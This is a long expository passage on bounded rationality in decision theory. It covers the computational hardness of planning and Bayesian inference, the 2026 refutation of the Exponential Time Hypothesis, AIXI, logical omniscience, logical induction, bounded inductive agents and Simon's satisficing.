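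Randomness helps in Thompson sampling, where the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues proved that the agent's expected shortfall from the best attainable value tends to zero. If the environment also allows recovery from mistakes, the agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, n.

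Asymptotic optimality is a strange goal when an agent can't recover from its mistakes. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent which walks into an inescapable hell counts as optimal, because no other action there would do better. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), which constructs an agent that meets the strong standard when its horizon is bounded, makes the same point about an agent that destroys itself at the first step. Asymptotic optimality can even require recklessness. *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that in an uncertain environment with traps, an agent can achieve it only by exploring so boldly that it eventually falls into one.

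### Judging a policy before and after the fact

Someone who tosses a coin to choose between the doors has an expected long-run average reward of ½, but her actual average will be either 0 or 1. If it is 1, her result makes her policy look better than it was. Watching her for longer won't correct that impression, because everything after the first step depends on that one toss.

Baumann and colleagues give conditions under which the average reward over one long life matches the expected average. Roughly, the policy must lead the agent from any starting point to the same set of situations, which it then keeps returning to. The coin tosser doesn't meet this requirement because she may end up behind either door. The delivery robot on the direct route does, because it always ends up destroyed, and its expected and actual long-run averages are both zero. The figure of 89 points per trip is misleading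 because it leaves out the trips the robot will never make, not because it is an expectation.

Baumann and colleagues conclude that if rewards are not ergodic, expected reward is a poor objective for anyone who cares how an individual agent fares. They also report that a standard learning algorithm lost money on the coin gamble with multiplying gains. But before the outcome is known, an agent has no actual result to judge by. A person whose dread of a life with nothing is stronger than her desire for a life of plenty can assign utilities to whole lives that reflect this, and still maximise expected utility.

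Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone can estimate an expected sum of rewards for an agent whose situation never repeats, because nobody can return the world to its starting point and try again. They propose judging the agent in hindsight by the situations it met. At each one, they compare the reward it could expect from then on with the reward it could have expected after a systematic change to its behaviour, such as switching to a fixed policy. The agent is adapting well if the average gain from every such change tends to zero or below.

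This measure needs hardly any assumptions about the environment, but it takes the agent's past as given. An agent behind the wrong door can't gain anything by changing its policy now, so it soon has almost no regret. Plaut and colleagues object to comparisons of this kind when the stakes are high, because a robotic vehicle can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. Bowling and Elelimy accept that their measure can't rank agents, because different agents meet different situations. It can test whether an agent is learning from its experience, but choosing which of two agents to send through the doors still requires an expectation formed beforehand.

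## How hard the best choice is to compute

Suppose an agent has two possible actions at every step and sees one of two signals after each. A deterministic policy specifies an action for the first step, one for each of the two signals that may follow, one for each of the four possible pairs of signals after that, and so on. Over five steps that makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 choices between two actions, so there are 2³¹ policies, or about two billion. Over ten steps there are 2¹⁰²³, a number with 308 digits.

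An agent that compared these policies one by one would never finish, but it can instead start from the last step, work out the best action there for every possible history, and use those results to find the best action one step earlier. Ten steps give only 349,525 histories, which a laptop can process in a moment. But each extra step multiplies the number of histories by about four, and fifty steps give more than 10²⁹. To plan that far ahead, the agent needs a shortcut that avoids most of the histories. Such shortcuts exist for some decision problems but almost certainly not for others.

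### Four classes of problems

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work grows with the length n of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most C × nᵏ steps for some fixed C and k. When n is 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, so theorists use polynomial time as a rough boundary of what is feasible. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. Three larger classes matter here:

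- NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. The assignment itself is the proof.
- PP contains questions about majorities, such as MAJSAT, which asks whether more than half of all the assignments make the formula true. A single assignment no longer proves anything, and the obvious method is to count.
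- PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Each class contains the ones before it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every other problem in the class.

Nobody has proved that any of these classes is larger than P, though most theorists think they all are. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two reasons for believing that P ≠ NP, and treats the second as more compelling: many people have looked for a fast SAT algorithm and failed, and such an algorithm would solve every other problem in NP as well. If P ≠ NP, then P also differs from PP and PSPACE, so a hardness result that assumes only P ≠ PSPACE is safer than one that assumes P ≠ NP.

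### Planning with and without hidden information

In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) examined how the difficulty of planning depends on what the agent can see. In a fully observed Markov decision process, the agent always sees the world's present state. It can then find the best policy in polynomial time, whether the goal is to maximise total reward over a fixed horizon, discounted reward or long-run average reward. This is possible because the earlier history is irrelevant once the present state is known. With 1,000 states, two actions and fifty steps, working backwards from the last step takes about 100 million multiplications.

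However, the time is polynomial in the number of conditions, which can be enormous. A world that takes 100 yes-or-no facts to describe has 2¹⁰⁰ conditions. Chess players can see the whole board, but no computer can go through all the possible positions.

If the agent receives no signals, the problem is NP-complete. A plan is then a list of actions, and its expected reward can be checked by updating the probabilities of the conditions step by step, but finding a good list is hard. If the agent receives partial signals, the problem over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. Even writing down the policy may take too long, because it can need a different action for each of exponentially many histories. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that, in general, an agent with polynomial time and memory while it acts most likely can't follow an optimal policy, even after unlimited preparation.

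Finding the best policy is hard even if the agent considers only policies with short descriptions. According to *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies*, calculating the expected reward of one such policy is PP-complete, because the reward is a sum over a vast number of possible sequences of events. Finding the best small policy is harder still, being complete for the class of problems that would be in NP if PP questions could be answered in a single step.

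Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that, without a fixed horizon, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some plan reaches a goal with more than a given probability. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that this is true even when the agent observes nothing. In that case, a plan is a sequence of actions of any length, and there is no general point at which it is safe to stop searching, because a longer sequence may do better. The result extends to partially observed problems with undiscounted total reward, because reaching a goal is the special case in which only the goal gives a reward.

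Discounting lets an agent approximate the answer by ignoring the distant future, though the exact question remains undecidable. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, everything after the first hundred steps is worth less than 0.0003 in total. The remaining problem is finite but may still be intractable. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that for several versions of the problem, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the best. Some of these results rely on the assumption that P differs from NP or PSPACE, and others need no assumption.

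The best choice can be even harder to compute when several agents cooperate. If they share a goal but each sees only its own signals, finding the best joint policy is NEXP-hard. Theorists have proved that NEXP is larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case of this problem.

### Interpreting a single signal

*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu 2026) shows that a single choice between two acts can also be intractable. In Liu's model, the states, acts, utilities and prior probabilities are fixed, and there may be only two states and two acts. A process takes the true state and a series of coin tosses and outputs a signal. The agent sees the signal and knows exactly how the process works. An investor, for example, may understand how a firm's condition, its record-keeping and its audit lead to the published accounts.

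The process is easy to simulate, but to apply Bayes's rule, the agent needs the probability of the signal in each state. That probability depends on how many of the possible sequences of tosses would have produced the signal, and a hundred tosses have 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences.

Liu proves that if P ≠ PP, a polynomial-time algorithm that always finds the best act exists only when one act is best in every state. In that case the agent can ignore the signal and take that act. In every other case, the agent could use such an algorithm to solve MAJSAT.

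The first walker with the umbrella can illustrate the proof. Her probability of rain is 0.6, and she should carry the umbrella whenever it is above one half. Suppose a weather station picks random truth values for the variables of some formula. If they make the formula true, a red light comes on with probability 0.6, whatever the weather will be. If they make it false, the light comes on with probability 0.4 when rain is coming and 0.9 when it isn't. By Bayes's rule, a red light should leave the walker with a 0.6 probability of rain in the first case and 0.4 in the second. She can't see which case she is in, but the light is equally likely in both, so her probability of rain should be

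0.4 + 0.2 × z

where z is the share of all assignments that make the formula true. She should therefore take the umbrella exactly when z is above one half, which is the question MAJSAT asks. (Liu modifies the formula slightly to rule out ties.) There are only two possible signals, light or no light, so the difficulty doesn't come from having many signals to interpret.

Much of the difficulty comes from requiring an exactly optimal act. If the formula has 100 variables and z exceeds one half by a single assignment, the walker loses only about 10⁻³⁰ units of utility by choosing wrongly, which is negligible. She could estimate z well enough to avoid any serious loss by simulating the station a few thousand times.

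Liu therefore requires only that, after every possible signal, the agent's act have at least a fraction c of the highest expected utility available. Such fractions require positive utilities, so we add 10 to each of the walker's utilities. Carrying the umbrella is then worth 15 in any weather, and leaving it behind is worth 10 in rain and 20 when it is dry. If she ignores the signal and always carries it, she gets 100 per cent of the highest available utility in rain and 75 per cent when it is dry. Liu proves that if P ≠ NP, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 75 per cent.

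Suppose such an algorithm existed, and someone wanted to know whether a long formula can be made true. She sets its first variable to true to get one shorter formula, and to false to get another. She then designs a light that comes on before rain only if a random assignment satisfies the first shorter formula, and before dry weather only if it satisfies the second. She runs the algorithm to find out what to do when the light is on.

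If the answer is to carry the umbrella, the light can't be proof of dry weather, since carrying the umbrella would then achieve only 75 per cent. So the second formula is not the only one that can be true, and she can safely discard it. If the answer is to leave the umbrella, she can discard the first formula, because leaving the umbrella achieves only 67 per cent in certain rain. She repeats this for each variable, so after 100 rounds a formula with 100 variables has shrunk to a single assignment. She can then check that assignment, which would solve SAT in polynomial time.

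The figure of 75 per cent means little in itself, because it depends on the 10 units added to each utility, and the zero of a utility scale is a convention. But for any zero that keeps the utilities positive, the limit is still what the agent could guarantee by ignoring the signal.

The light in this construction might come on only once in 2¹⁰⁰ days, in which case mistakes about it would hardly matter. Liu therefore next judges the agent by its average payoff over all signals. Always carrying the umbrella is worth 15 to the walker, and knowing the weather in advance would be worth 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 20 = 17. Liu proves that no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomised one, can guarantee more than 15/17, or 88 per cent, of what a perfect Bayesian would achieve with the same signals.

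This result assumes BPP ≠ SZK, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. This assumption implies that no efficient randomised algorithm can tell whether two simulation programs have almost the same range of outputs or almost entirely different ones. Suppose one program produces the signal when rain is coming and the other produces it when rain isn't coming. If their outputs differ, the signal reveals the weather, and an algorithm with a better guarantee must average well over 15. If their outputs are the same, the signal is useless and no algorithm can do better than 15. Simulating the algorithm's choices would therefore show whether the programs' outputs differ.

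The construction relies on an exponential number of possible signals. If there are only a few, a simple method works. The agent simulates the process many times in each state, counts how often each signal appears, and chooses the act that would have done best in the simulations. With ten signals, Liu's formula implies that about 9,000 simulations per state would give the walker 99 per cent confidence of reaching 95 per cent of the best possible average. With a thousand signals, she would need about 500,000. The method can still fail badly after a rare signal that never appeared in the simulations, so it doesn't contradict the earlier results.

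In other problems the difficulty comes from the number of acts. Liu cites work by the economist Modibo Camara (2022) on choosing among many goods. A shopper who can buy or skip each of 50 goods has about 10¹⁵ possible baskets. If the value of a basket is the sum of the values of its contents, she can decide about each good separately. She may not have this shortcut if the goods interact, as a printer and its ink do. Camara suggests that this may explain narrow bracketing, the habit of making each decision on its own, which would otherwise look like a mistake.

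### Worst cases and typical cases

These worst-case theorems show that no single algorithm is both correct and fast on every problem of a given kind, but they don't show how many of those problems are hard. Liu stresses that many signals may be easy to interpret because the process that produces them has a helpful structure. An algorithm that takes exponential time in the worst case can still be fast on small or favourable inputs, and a polynomial-time algorithm can be too slow to use if C or k is large.

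SAT, the best-known example, is NP-complete, but modern solvers are so effective that the computer scientist Lance Fortnow doubts a proof of P = NP would add much in practice (*Another Step Towards Optiland*, Computational Complexity, 2026). He writes that we are running out of real-world problems, other than breaking codes, that would still need it. So the theorems rule out a general polynomial-time method for being perfectly rational, but they are much weaker evidence about any particular decision a person or machine has to make.

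### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P ≠ NP, SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, but it might still have one that is far faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments to n variables. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi formulated the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how much faster an algorithm could be. It states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three variables in each clause, needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. In *Exact Complexity and Satisfiability* (2013), Impagliazzo and Paturi explained that they called it a hypothesis because they were agnostic about whether it was true. But *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (2026) described an even stronger version as well accepted.

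Both versions are false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm, found by one of its AI models, that breaks the limit, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented another. OpenAI's algorithm takes a number of steps whose exponent is of the order of

n × log log n / √(log n)

This exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. If the hidden constant were 1, the exponent would still equal n at 65,536 variables and would be about two thirds of n at 2¹⁰⁰ variables. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, an input too large for any computer to store.

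Hardness results that assume only P ≠ NP, P ≠ PP or P ≠ PSPACE are unaffected, because the new algorithms don't run in polynomial time. These include Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's results on hidden information and Liu's on single signals. Liu's results on averages assume BPP ≠ SZK, which the refutation doesn't affect either, and the undecidability results need no such assumption. Fortnow adds in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the OpenAI algorithm gives nothing new for some other famous NP problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities.

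Results that assumed the hypothesis are now unproven. One is a 2010 theorem by Johan Kwisthout and colleagues about Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. It says that exact inference is efficient only in networks whose structure is close to a tree, which may still be true. The older proofs that exact inference (Gregory Cooper, 1990) and approximate inference (Paul Dagum and Michael Luby, 1993) in these networks are NP-hard don't depend on the hypothesis.

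### AIXI as the limiting case

The agents above at least know how their environment works. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, starts with every environment that a program could simulate. At step t of a life of m steps, it chooses

aₜ = argmax[aₜ] Σ[eₜ] … max[aₘ] Σ[eₘ] (rₜ + … + rₘ) × Σ[q] 2^(−ℓ(q))

The brackets show what each operation ranges over. Each a is an action, each e is what the agent perceives after it (an observation and a reward r), and q is a program of length ℓ(q) bits. The last sum covers all programs that, given the agent's actions, would output exactly the history so far and one imagined future. This sum is the future's weight, and a program that is ten bits shorter adds 1,024 times as much to it. AIXI multiplies the weight by the future's total reward. It then works backwards from the end of its life, summing over what it might perceive and taking the best action at each step,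 as the ten-step agent did.

No computer can evaluate this formula. It sums over infinitely many programs, and no general method can determine whether a program that has run for a long time without output will ever produce any, which is Alan Turing's halting problem. A computer could keep adding programs to the sum as they produce the right output, but it could not determine how much was still missing. Even with all the weights known, the number of futures would grow exponentially with the length of the agent's life.

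Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl uses only programs that it has proved never overestimate their reward, and at each step it takes the action from the program with the highest estimate. It performs at least as well as any agent within the same limits whose estimates have such a proof.

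AIXItl takes on the order of t × 2ˡ steps per decision, in addition to an initial search for proofs that is also exponential in the length of the proofs. If l is 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of ordinary text, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰¹. AIXItl shows that a computable agent can have this kind of guarantee, but nobody could run AIXItl with limits large enough to be interesting. Researchers have built rougher approximations that use random sampling and a narrower range of environments. These can play simple games, such as a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze.

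AIXI's choices also depend on the reference machine, the computer or programming language used to measure program length. Any general-purpose machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so changing the machine alters every length by at most a fixed number of bits. But if the translation takes 100 bits, an environment's weight can change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰. Since a bad enough prior can lead AIXI to follow a very poor policy, "the best agent" has no definite meaning until someone chooses the machine.

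Program length is also a poor guide to how much computation is needed, since a very short program may take an immense time to run. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) distinguishes the length of the shortest program for an output from the output's computational depth, which is the least computation needed to produce it from a program close to the shortest. AIXI weights hypotheses only by length, so it treats a short hypothesis as simple even if testing it takes a billion years.

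### The right move, too late

Russell and Subramanian call an agent calculatively rational if it eventually returns what would have been the best choice when it began to deliberate. They say that artificial intelligence had mostly studied this kind of rationality. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, thought that researchers should first build systems that could in principle find the right answer, and make them practical later. Russell and Subramanian think he was probably right about the field's early years, but they doubt that programs designed this way are good starting points for fast ones. Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman proposed restricting agents to environments simple enough for them to compute the best choice in time.

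A chess program that searches every line of play to the end is calculatively rational, because chess is finite and the search would eventually find the best move. Russell and Subramanian suggest that such a program may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, which is about 6 × 10⁴⁴ years if a player has three minutes for a move. They define an agent's behaviour as what it does at every moment, including when it is still thinking and does nothing. By that definition, the program behaves exactly like one that never moves, so it loses on time.

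## Uncertainty about the results of one's own reasoning

An agent that must act before it finishes a calculation has to guess how the calculation would turn out. A chess player with a minute left may judge that a sacrifice probably works without checking every reply. The probability axioms don't allow what seems the natural approach, which is to give such guesses probabilities, like those of rain, and then maximise expected utility as usual.

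### A bet on a digit of π

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. A bettor who hasn't computed the digit and knows no reason to favour any digit would sensibly value the ticket at 10 cents, which amounts to a probability of 0.1.

The axioms imply that if A logically implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so it follows from every statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016) that the bettor must then be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, so her probability should be 1. If the digit is not a 7, similar reasoning makes her probability 0, so 0.1 is wrong in either case. Philosophers use the term "logical omniscience" for this built-in certainty about every logical and mathematical truth.

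The decision table makes the same assumption. The digit is the same in every state, so the ticket pays either $1 in every column or nothing in every column, and no column represents the digit turning out to be a 3. Bayes's rule doesn't help, because it updates probabilities after an observation, and the bettor can settle this question just by thinking.

Savage raised the problem against his own theory. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, first published in 1967) quotes him as saying that someone required to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to comply fully with the theory. Savage added that this "would really be wasteful if the cost of computation were more than the prize".

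One might deny that the bettor has a probability of 0.1. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, notes that "credence", the philosophers' word for degree of belief, is a theoretical term. We observe people saying they don't know the 12th digit of π, or making stupid moves at chess, and it takes further argument to show that they doubt a necessary truth. This is a fair warning about how to describe people's minds, but the bettor still has to decide how much to pay for the ticket.

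### Weaker axioms

Hacking's remedy was to tie the axioms to what a person knows instead of what logic implies. A statement is possible for her unless she knows it is false, and she may know the premises of an argument without having drawn its conclusion. The bettor knows that the digit has exactly one value, so her probabilities for the ten candidates must add up to 1. She doesn't yet know what the definition of π implies about this digit, so she may give 7 a probability of 0.1. Once she has calculated the digit, she must change that probability to 0 or 1.

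The statistician I. J. Good discussed the problem in 1950, and in 1977 he gave the name "dynamic probabilities" to estimates that can change through thought alone. For example, a chess player's estimate of how likely a move is to win can rise and fall as she analyses it, though the position stays the same. Critch and Krueger (2020) explain in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that estimates made with limited computing power can't be expected to obey the usual axioms, because obeying them also takes computation.

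Weakening the axioms permits the sensible price but doesn't require it. The bettor could also give 7 a probability of 0.9 and divide the remaining 0.1 among the other nine digits. Garrabrant and colleagues make this complaint about all proposals that suspend a logical constraint until someone has proved it, because such proposals don't specify what probability the agent should use in the meantime.

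### What the bookmaker has to know

The best-known argument for the probability axioms, which goes back to Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, resembles the money-pump argument. If someone's betting prices violate the axioms, a bookmaker can offer her a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that is certain to lose her money.

Suppose the bettor will buy or sell any ticket at her stated price. If she prices the ten tickets for the digits 0 to 9 at 12 cents each, the bookmaker can sell her the whole set for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays its $1, so she loses 20 cents. The bookmaker needs to know only that the digit has some value, which she also knows.

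If she prices each ticket at 10 cents, that knowledge no longer guarantees him a profit. To be certain of one, he has to compute the digit or learn it from someone who has. If it is a 7, he buys her ticket for 10 cents and collects $1; otherwise he sells her the ticket and keeps the 10 cents. As Garrabrant and colleagues report, the philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that the bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the bettor doesn't, so only a logically omniscient bettor is safe from every Dutch book.

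Her loss is certain in the sense that it happens in every logically possible state. But a bookmaker who learned the result of a horse race early could also guarantee a profit, and that wouldn't make the bettor's earlier prices irrational. A defender of logical omniscience may reply that she could have worked out the digit but couldn't have foreseen the race. Yet if the calculation would take time and computation worth more than the stakes, she does better not to do it. She would be foolish to keep trading large sums with a stranger who might own a computer, but she can avoid that by limiting her bets or by treating his eagerness as evidence about the digit.

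The Dutch book argument therefore gives the bettor a good reason to remove inconsistencies she can notice, such as ten prices that add up to $1.20, but no reason to be certain of every theorem. Hacking and Eells both wanted to weaken the argument in this way.

### Probabilities that no program can compute

The axioms still make sense as an ideal for an agent with unlimited time when the questions are about digits of π, because a program can eventually compute any digit. But this ideal fails for arithmetic as a whole, even if the axioms demand certainty only about what one can prove from Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers.

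No program can calculate, to any desired accuracy, probabilities that give 1 to every provable statement and 0 to every refutable one. If one could, we could run it until each answer was accurate to within 0.2 and check whether the result was above one half. This would sort all statements into two groups, with every provable statement in one and every refutable statement in the other, which logicians have proved no program can do.

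Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that a program can at best approach such probabilities in the limit. Its guesses converge on the right value, but no one can tell at any step how close the latest guess is, or whether it is too high or too low.

Many theorists also find it natural to require that the probability that all numbers have some property is the limit of the probability that the first n of them have it. Mercier and colleagues prove that, with this condition added, the only probabilities left give 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. By a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, such a function can't even be defined in the language of arithmetic. So a limited agent's probabilities can't be a rough version of ones that an agent with more time would eventually finish computing.

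### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the bookmaker but limit how fast he can think. They imagine a market with a ticket for every sentence of a formal language, each worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The market works as follows:

1. Each day, a slow process adds to a list of proved theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.
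2. The agent sets a price between 0 and $1 for each sentence. This is its probability for the sentence on that day.
3. Programs called traders buy and sell at those prices. A trader can use the whole history of prices, but the time it takes to devise its strategy for day n may grow only polynomially with n.
4. A trader's holdings are valued under every assignment of true and false to the sentences that fits the theorems listed so far and the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not". This gives a range of plausible values.

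A trader exploits the market if, over all days, its plausible losses never exceed some fixed amount but its plausible gains grow without limit. An agent is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit its prices.

If the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader can exploit the market by buying one ticket a day. The trader risks only what it spends before the theorem appears on the list, and every purchase after that gains 50 cents. A trader that happens to contain the 87,653rd digit of π can make 90 cents on one ticket, but this isn't exploitation if it cannot repeat the gain. The criterion therefore allows ignorance of particular facts and rules out only mistakes that a fast program can profit from indefinitely.

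The fourth step matters because some sentences are neither provable nor refutable. As *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains, a market that paid out only on proof would merely estimate whether each sentence was provable. Suppose the list contains "A or B", but neither A nor B is provable. A trader who buys ten tickets on A at 20 cents each and ten on B at 30 cents each spends $5. The tickets are worth at least $10 in every remaining assignment, so the trader gains at least $5 even though none of them ever pays out.

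Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can generate prices of this kind. For any one trader, the program can find prices at which that trader doesn't trade. It combines the traders into one large trader, adding more of them every day, and sets prices at which the combined trader doesn't trade. This requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so that a trader who buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between. Without this requirement, a trader could trade at every price. For example, if a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, a trader could buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 or above.

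### What happens to the prices

Every price converges, because if one kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could profit without limit by buying low and selling high. The limiting prices obey the probability axioms. They are $1 for every theorem, $0 for every refutable sentence, and strictly between the two for every other sentence.

The price of a ticket that pays $1 if a particular digit of π is 7 ends at $0 or $1, once the list of theorems settles the digit. To see how prices behave before then, suppose that on each day n the agent prices a new ticket, on a digit so remote that no trader can compute it in time. If no trader can pick out in advance a subset of these digits in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten, the price of the nth ticket on day n approaches 10 cents. If the agent kept pricing tickets at 15 cents, a trader could keep selling them. It would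 collect 15 cents a ticket and pay out $1 on about one in ten, for an average gain of 5 cents. For each new digit, the prices of the ten tickets, one for each possible value, also come to add up to about $1.

The agent can also learn to trust theorems before their proofs arrive. If a fast method generates an endless series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if its proof won't appear on the list for another billion days. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

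### No guarantee for today

These results all concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days makes no difference to whether an agent is a logical inductor. A logical inductor would still qualify if every price were set to zero on day 23, or for the first million years. So although the agent learns to set a price of 10 cents for very remote digits, the criterion allows it to charge 90 cents for the 87,653rd digit today.

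Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently, has poor bounds on how fast its prices improve, and has no way to select which questions are worth working on. Critch and Krueger add that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need.

Mercier and colleagues argue more generally that a probability we can compute only in the limit is useless to finite beings. Statisticians also rely on results that hold only as samples grow, but they often know how quickly the error shrinks. Mercier and colleagues' objection is strong if logical induction is meant to guide a particular bet, but weaker if it is meant to describe what good reasoning about unproved statements would eventually achieve. Levine still presents logical induction as a mathematically precise way for a limited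 agent to update its confidence as proofs come in.

### From prices to choices

Logical induction gives an agent beliefs but not a rule for choosing actions. The agent could maximise expected utility using the market's prices as probabilities, but it would then have to estimate what each option would yield if chosen, including options it can predict it will reject.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with an adversarial offer. The agent can choose a safe option, which pays 0.5 for certain, or a second option, which pays 1 if the agent's own program, run on this problem, chooses the safe option, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that followed a fixed procedure would know what it was going to choose. Whichever option that was, the other would pay more, so no such agent can choose the best option.

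Their solution is to test whole ways of choosing by the rewards they bring. The agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each, it picks an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then observes the reward of that option only. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and attach a promised reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

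- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
- It turns down a hypothesis that promises more than its own estimate only finitely many times, unless the hypothesis fails its tests. To test a hypothesis, the agent follows its recommendation. The hypothesis fails if the total of its rewards minus its promises, over all its tests, falls without limit.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take 20 cents or a ticket on a new, very remote digit of π. One hypothesis recommends taking the 20 cents and predicts a reward of 20 cents. Because this prediction is always correct, the agent's estimates must be at least 20 cents from some round on. The estimates also must not be too high on average, so the agent must earn 20 cents a round. The tickets pay only 10 cents on average, so it must take the 20 cents in almost every round.

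Another hypothesis predicts a 7 in every round, and so a reward of $1. The actual reward falls short by about 90 cents per test, so the agent can keep rejecting the hypothesis as long as it occasionally retests it.

Now suppose the sure payment is 5 cents. A hypothesis that recommends the ticket and promises 9 cents will deliver more than that on average, so the agent must eventually earn at least 9 cents a round. The same goes for promises of 9.9 cents, 9.99 cents and so on. The agent therefore learns to take the tickets, although it started with no probability for any digit. This assumes that the agent can't predict the digits better than chance.

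### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent using an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and can bid up to its balance. The highest bidder chooses the agent's action, pays its bid, and receives the reward. Hypotheses that repeatedly bid more than the rewards they receive therefore run out of money. The agent also gives every hypothesis a small allowance each round so that these hypotheses can be tested again.

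In one suitable scheme, the ith hypothesis receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit over time, but the combined allowance per round shrinks towards zero. After a million rounds, all the allowances add up to about 24 units. The agent's estimates can have exceeded its rewards by at most this total, an average of about 0.000024 per round.

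The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, no agent that keeps to a given time limit can meet the standard for all hypotheses that run within the same limit.

### What the agent is sure to earn

If some option always pays at least a certain amount when the agent takes it, and a fast program can identify both the option and the amount, the agent's long-run average reward will be at least that amount. The agent will therefore take the safe option in the adversarial offer almost every time. By the same theorem, it learns to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. A similar guarantee covers options whose payoffs no sufficiently fast program can predict better than by guessing their average, such as the tickets on remote digits.

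These guarantees concern what the agent actually earns. Researchers more often require low regret, which in this setting means earning nearly as much as the best single option would have earned if taken every time. In the adversarial offer, an agent that always plays safe earns 0.5 a round, but the risky option would have paid 1 each time, so its regret is 0.5 a round. Alternating between the options would halve its regret to 0.25 a round, but would also halve its earnings to 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues reject regret as a requirement for reasons like this.

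Their own standard has the same weakness as logical induction, since it guarantees nothing about any particular round. With the allowances above, the tenth hypothesis on the list would need about 270 million rounds to receive 20 cents, though it could start winning earlier if its rivals bid less. The guarantees also depend on the list, so an agent may miss a good strategy if no hypothesis on the list recommends it. Oesterheld and colleagues don't think any theory could determine how best to use ten hours of computing time on an arbitrary problem, or at what odds to bet on a given conjecture.

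The agent also considers only the reward for its present decision and ignores the effect on later ones. This makes the testing requirement dangerous where mistakes are permanent. In the corridor with the two unmarked doors, the agent must eventually try a door if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward for it than the agent estimates. The agent can still meet both conditions even if that door is the bad one.

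## When to stop thinking and act

An agent that can't work out the best act in time has to act before it has finished thinking. It may miss a much better act if it stops too early, or lose more from the delay than it gains from a better act if it stops too late. From the 1950s onwards the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that people and firms are always in this position, and that a theory of rational choice should start from it.

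### Satisficing

Simon objected to the "economic man" of the textbooks, who has complete information and unlimited power to compute. Schut and Wooldridge (2002) recount in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents* that Simon wanted to replace economic man with an "administrative man", who makes do with the information and computing ability that living creatures have. Such an agent satisfices, a word Simon made from "satisfy" and "suffice". It sets an acceptable level, which Simon called an aspiration level, examines options until one reaches that level, and takes it.

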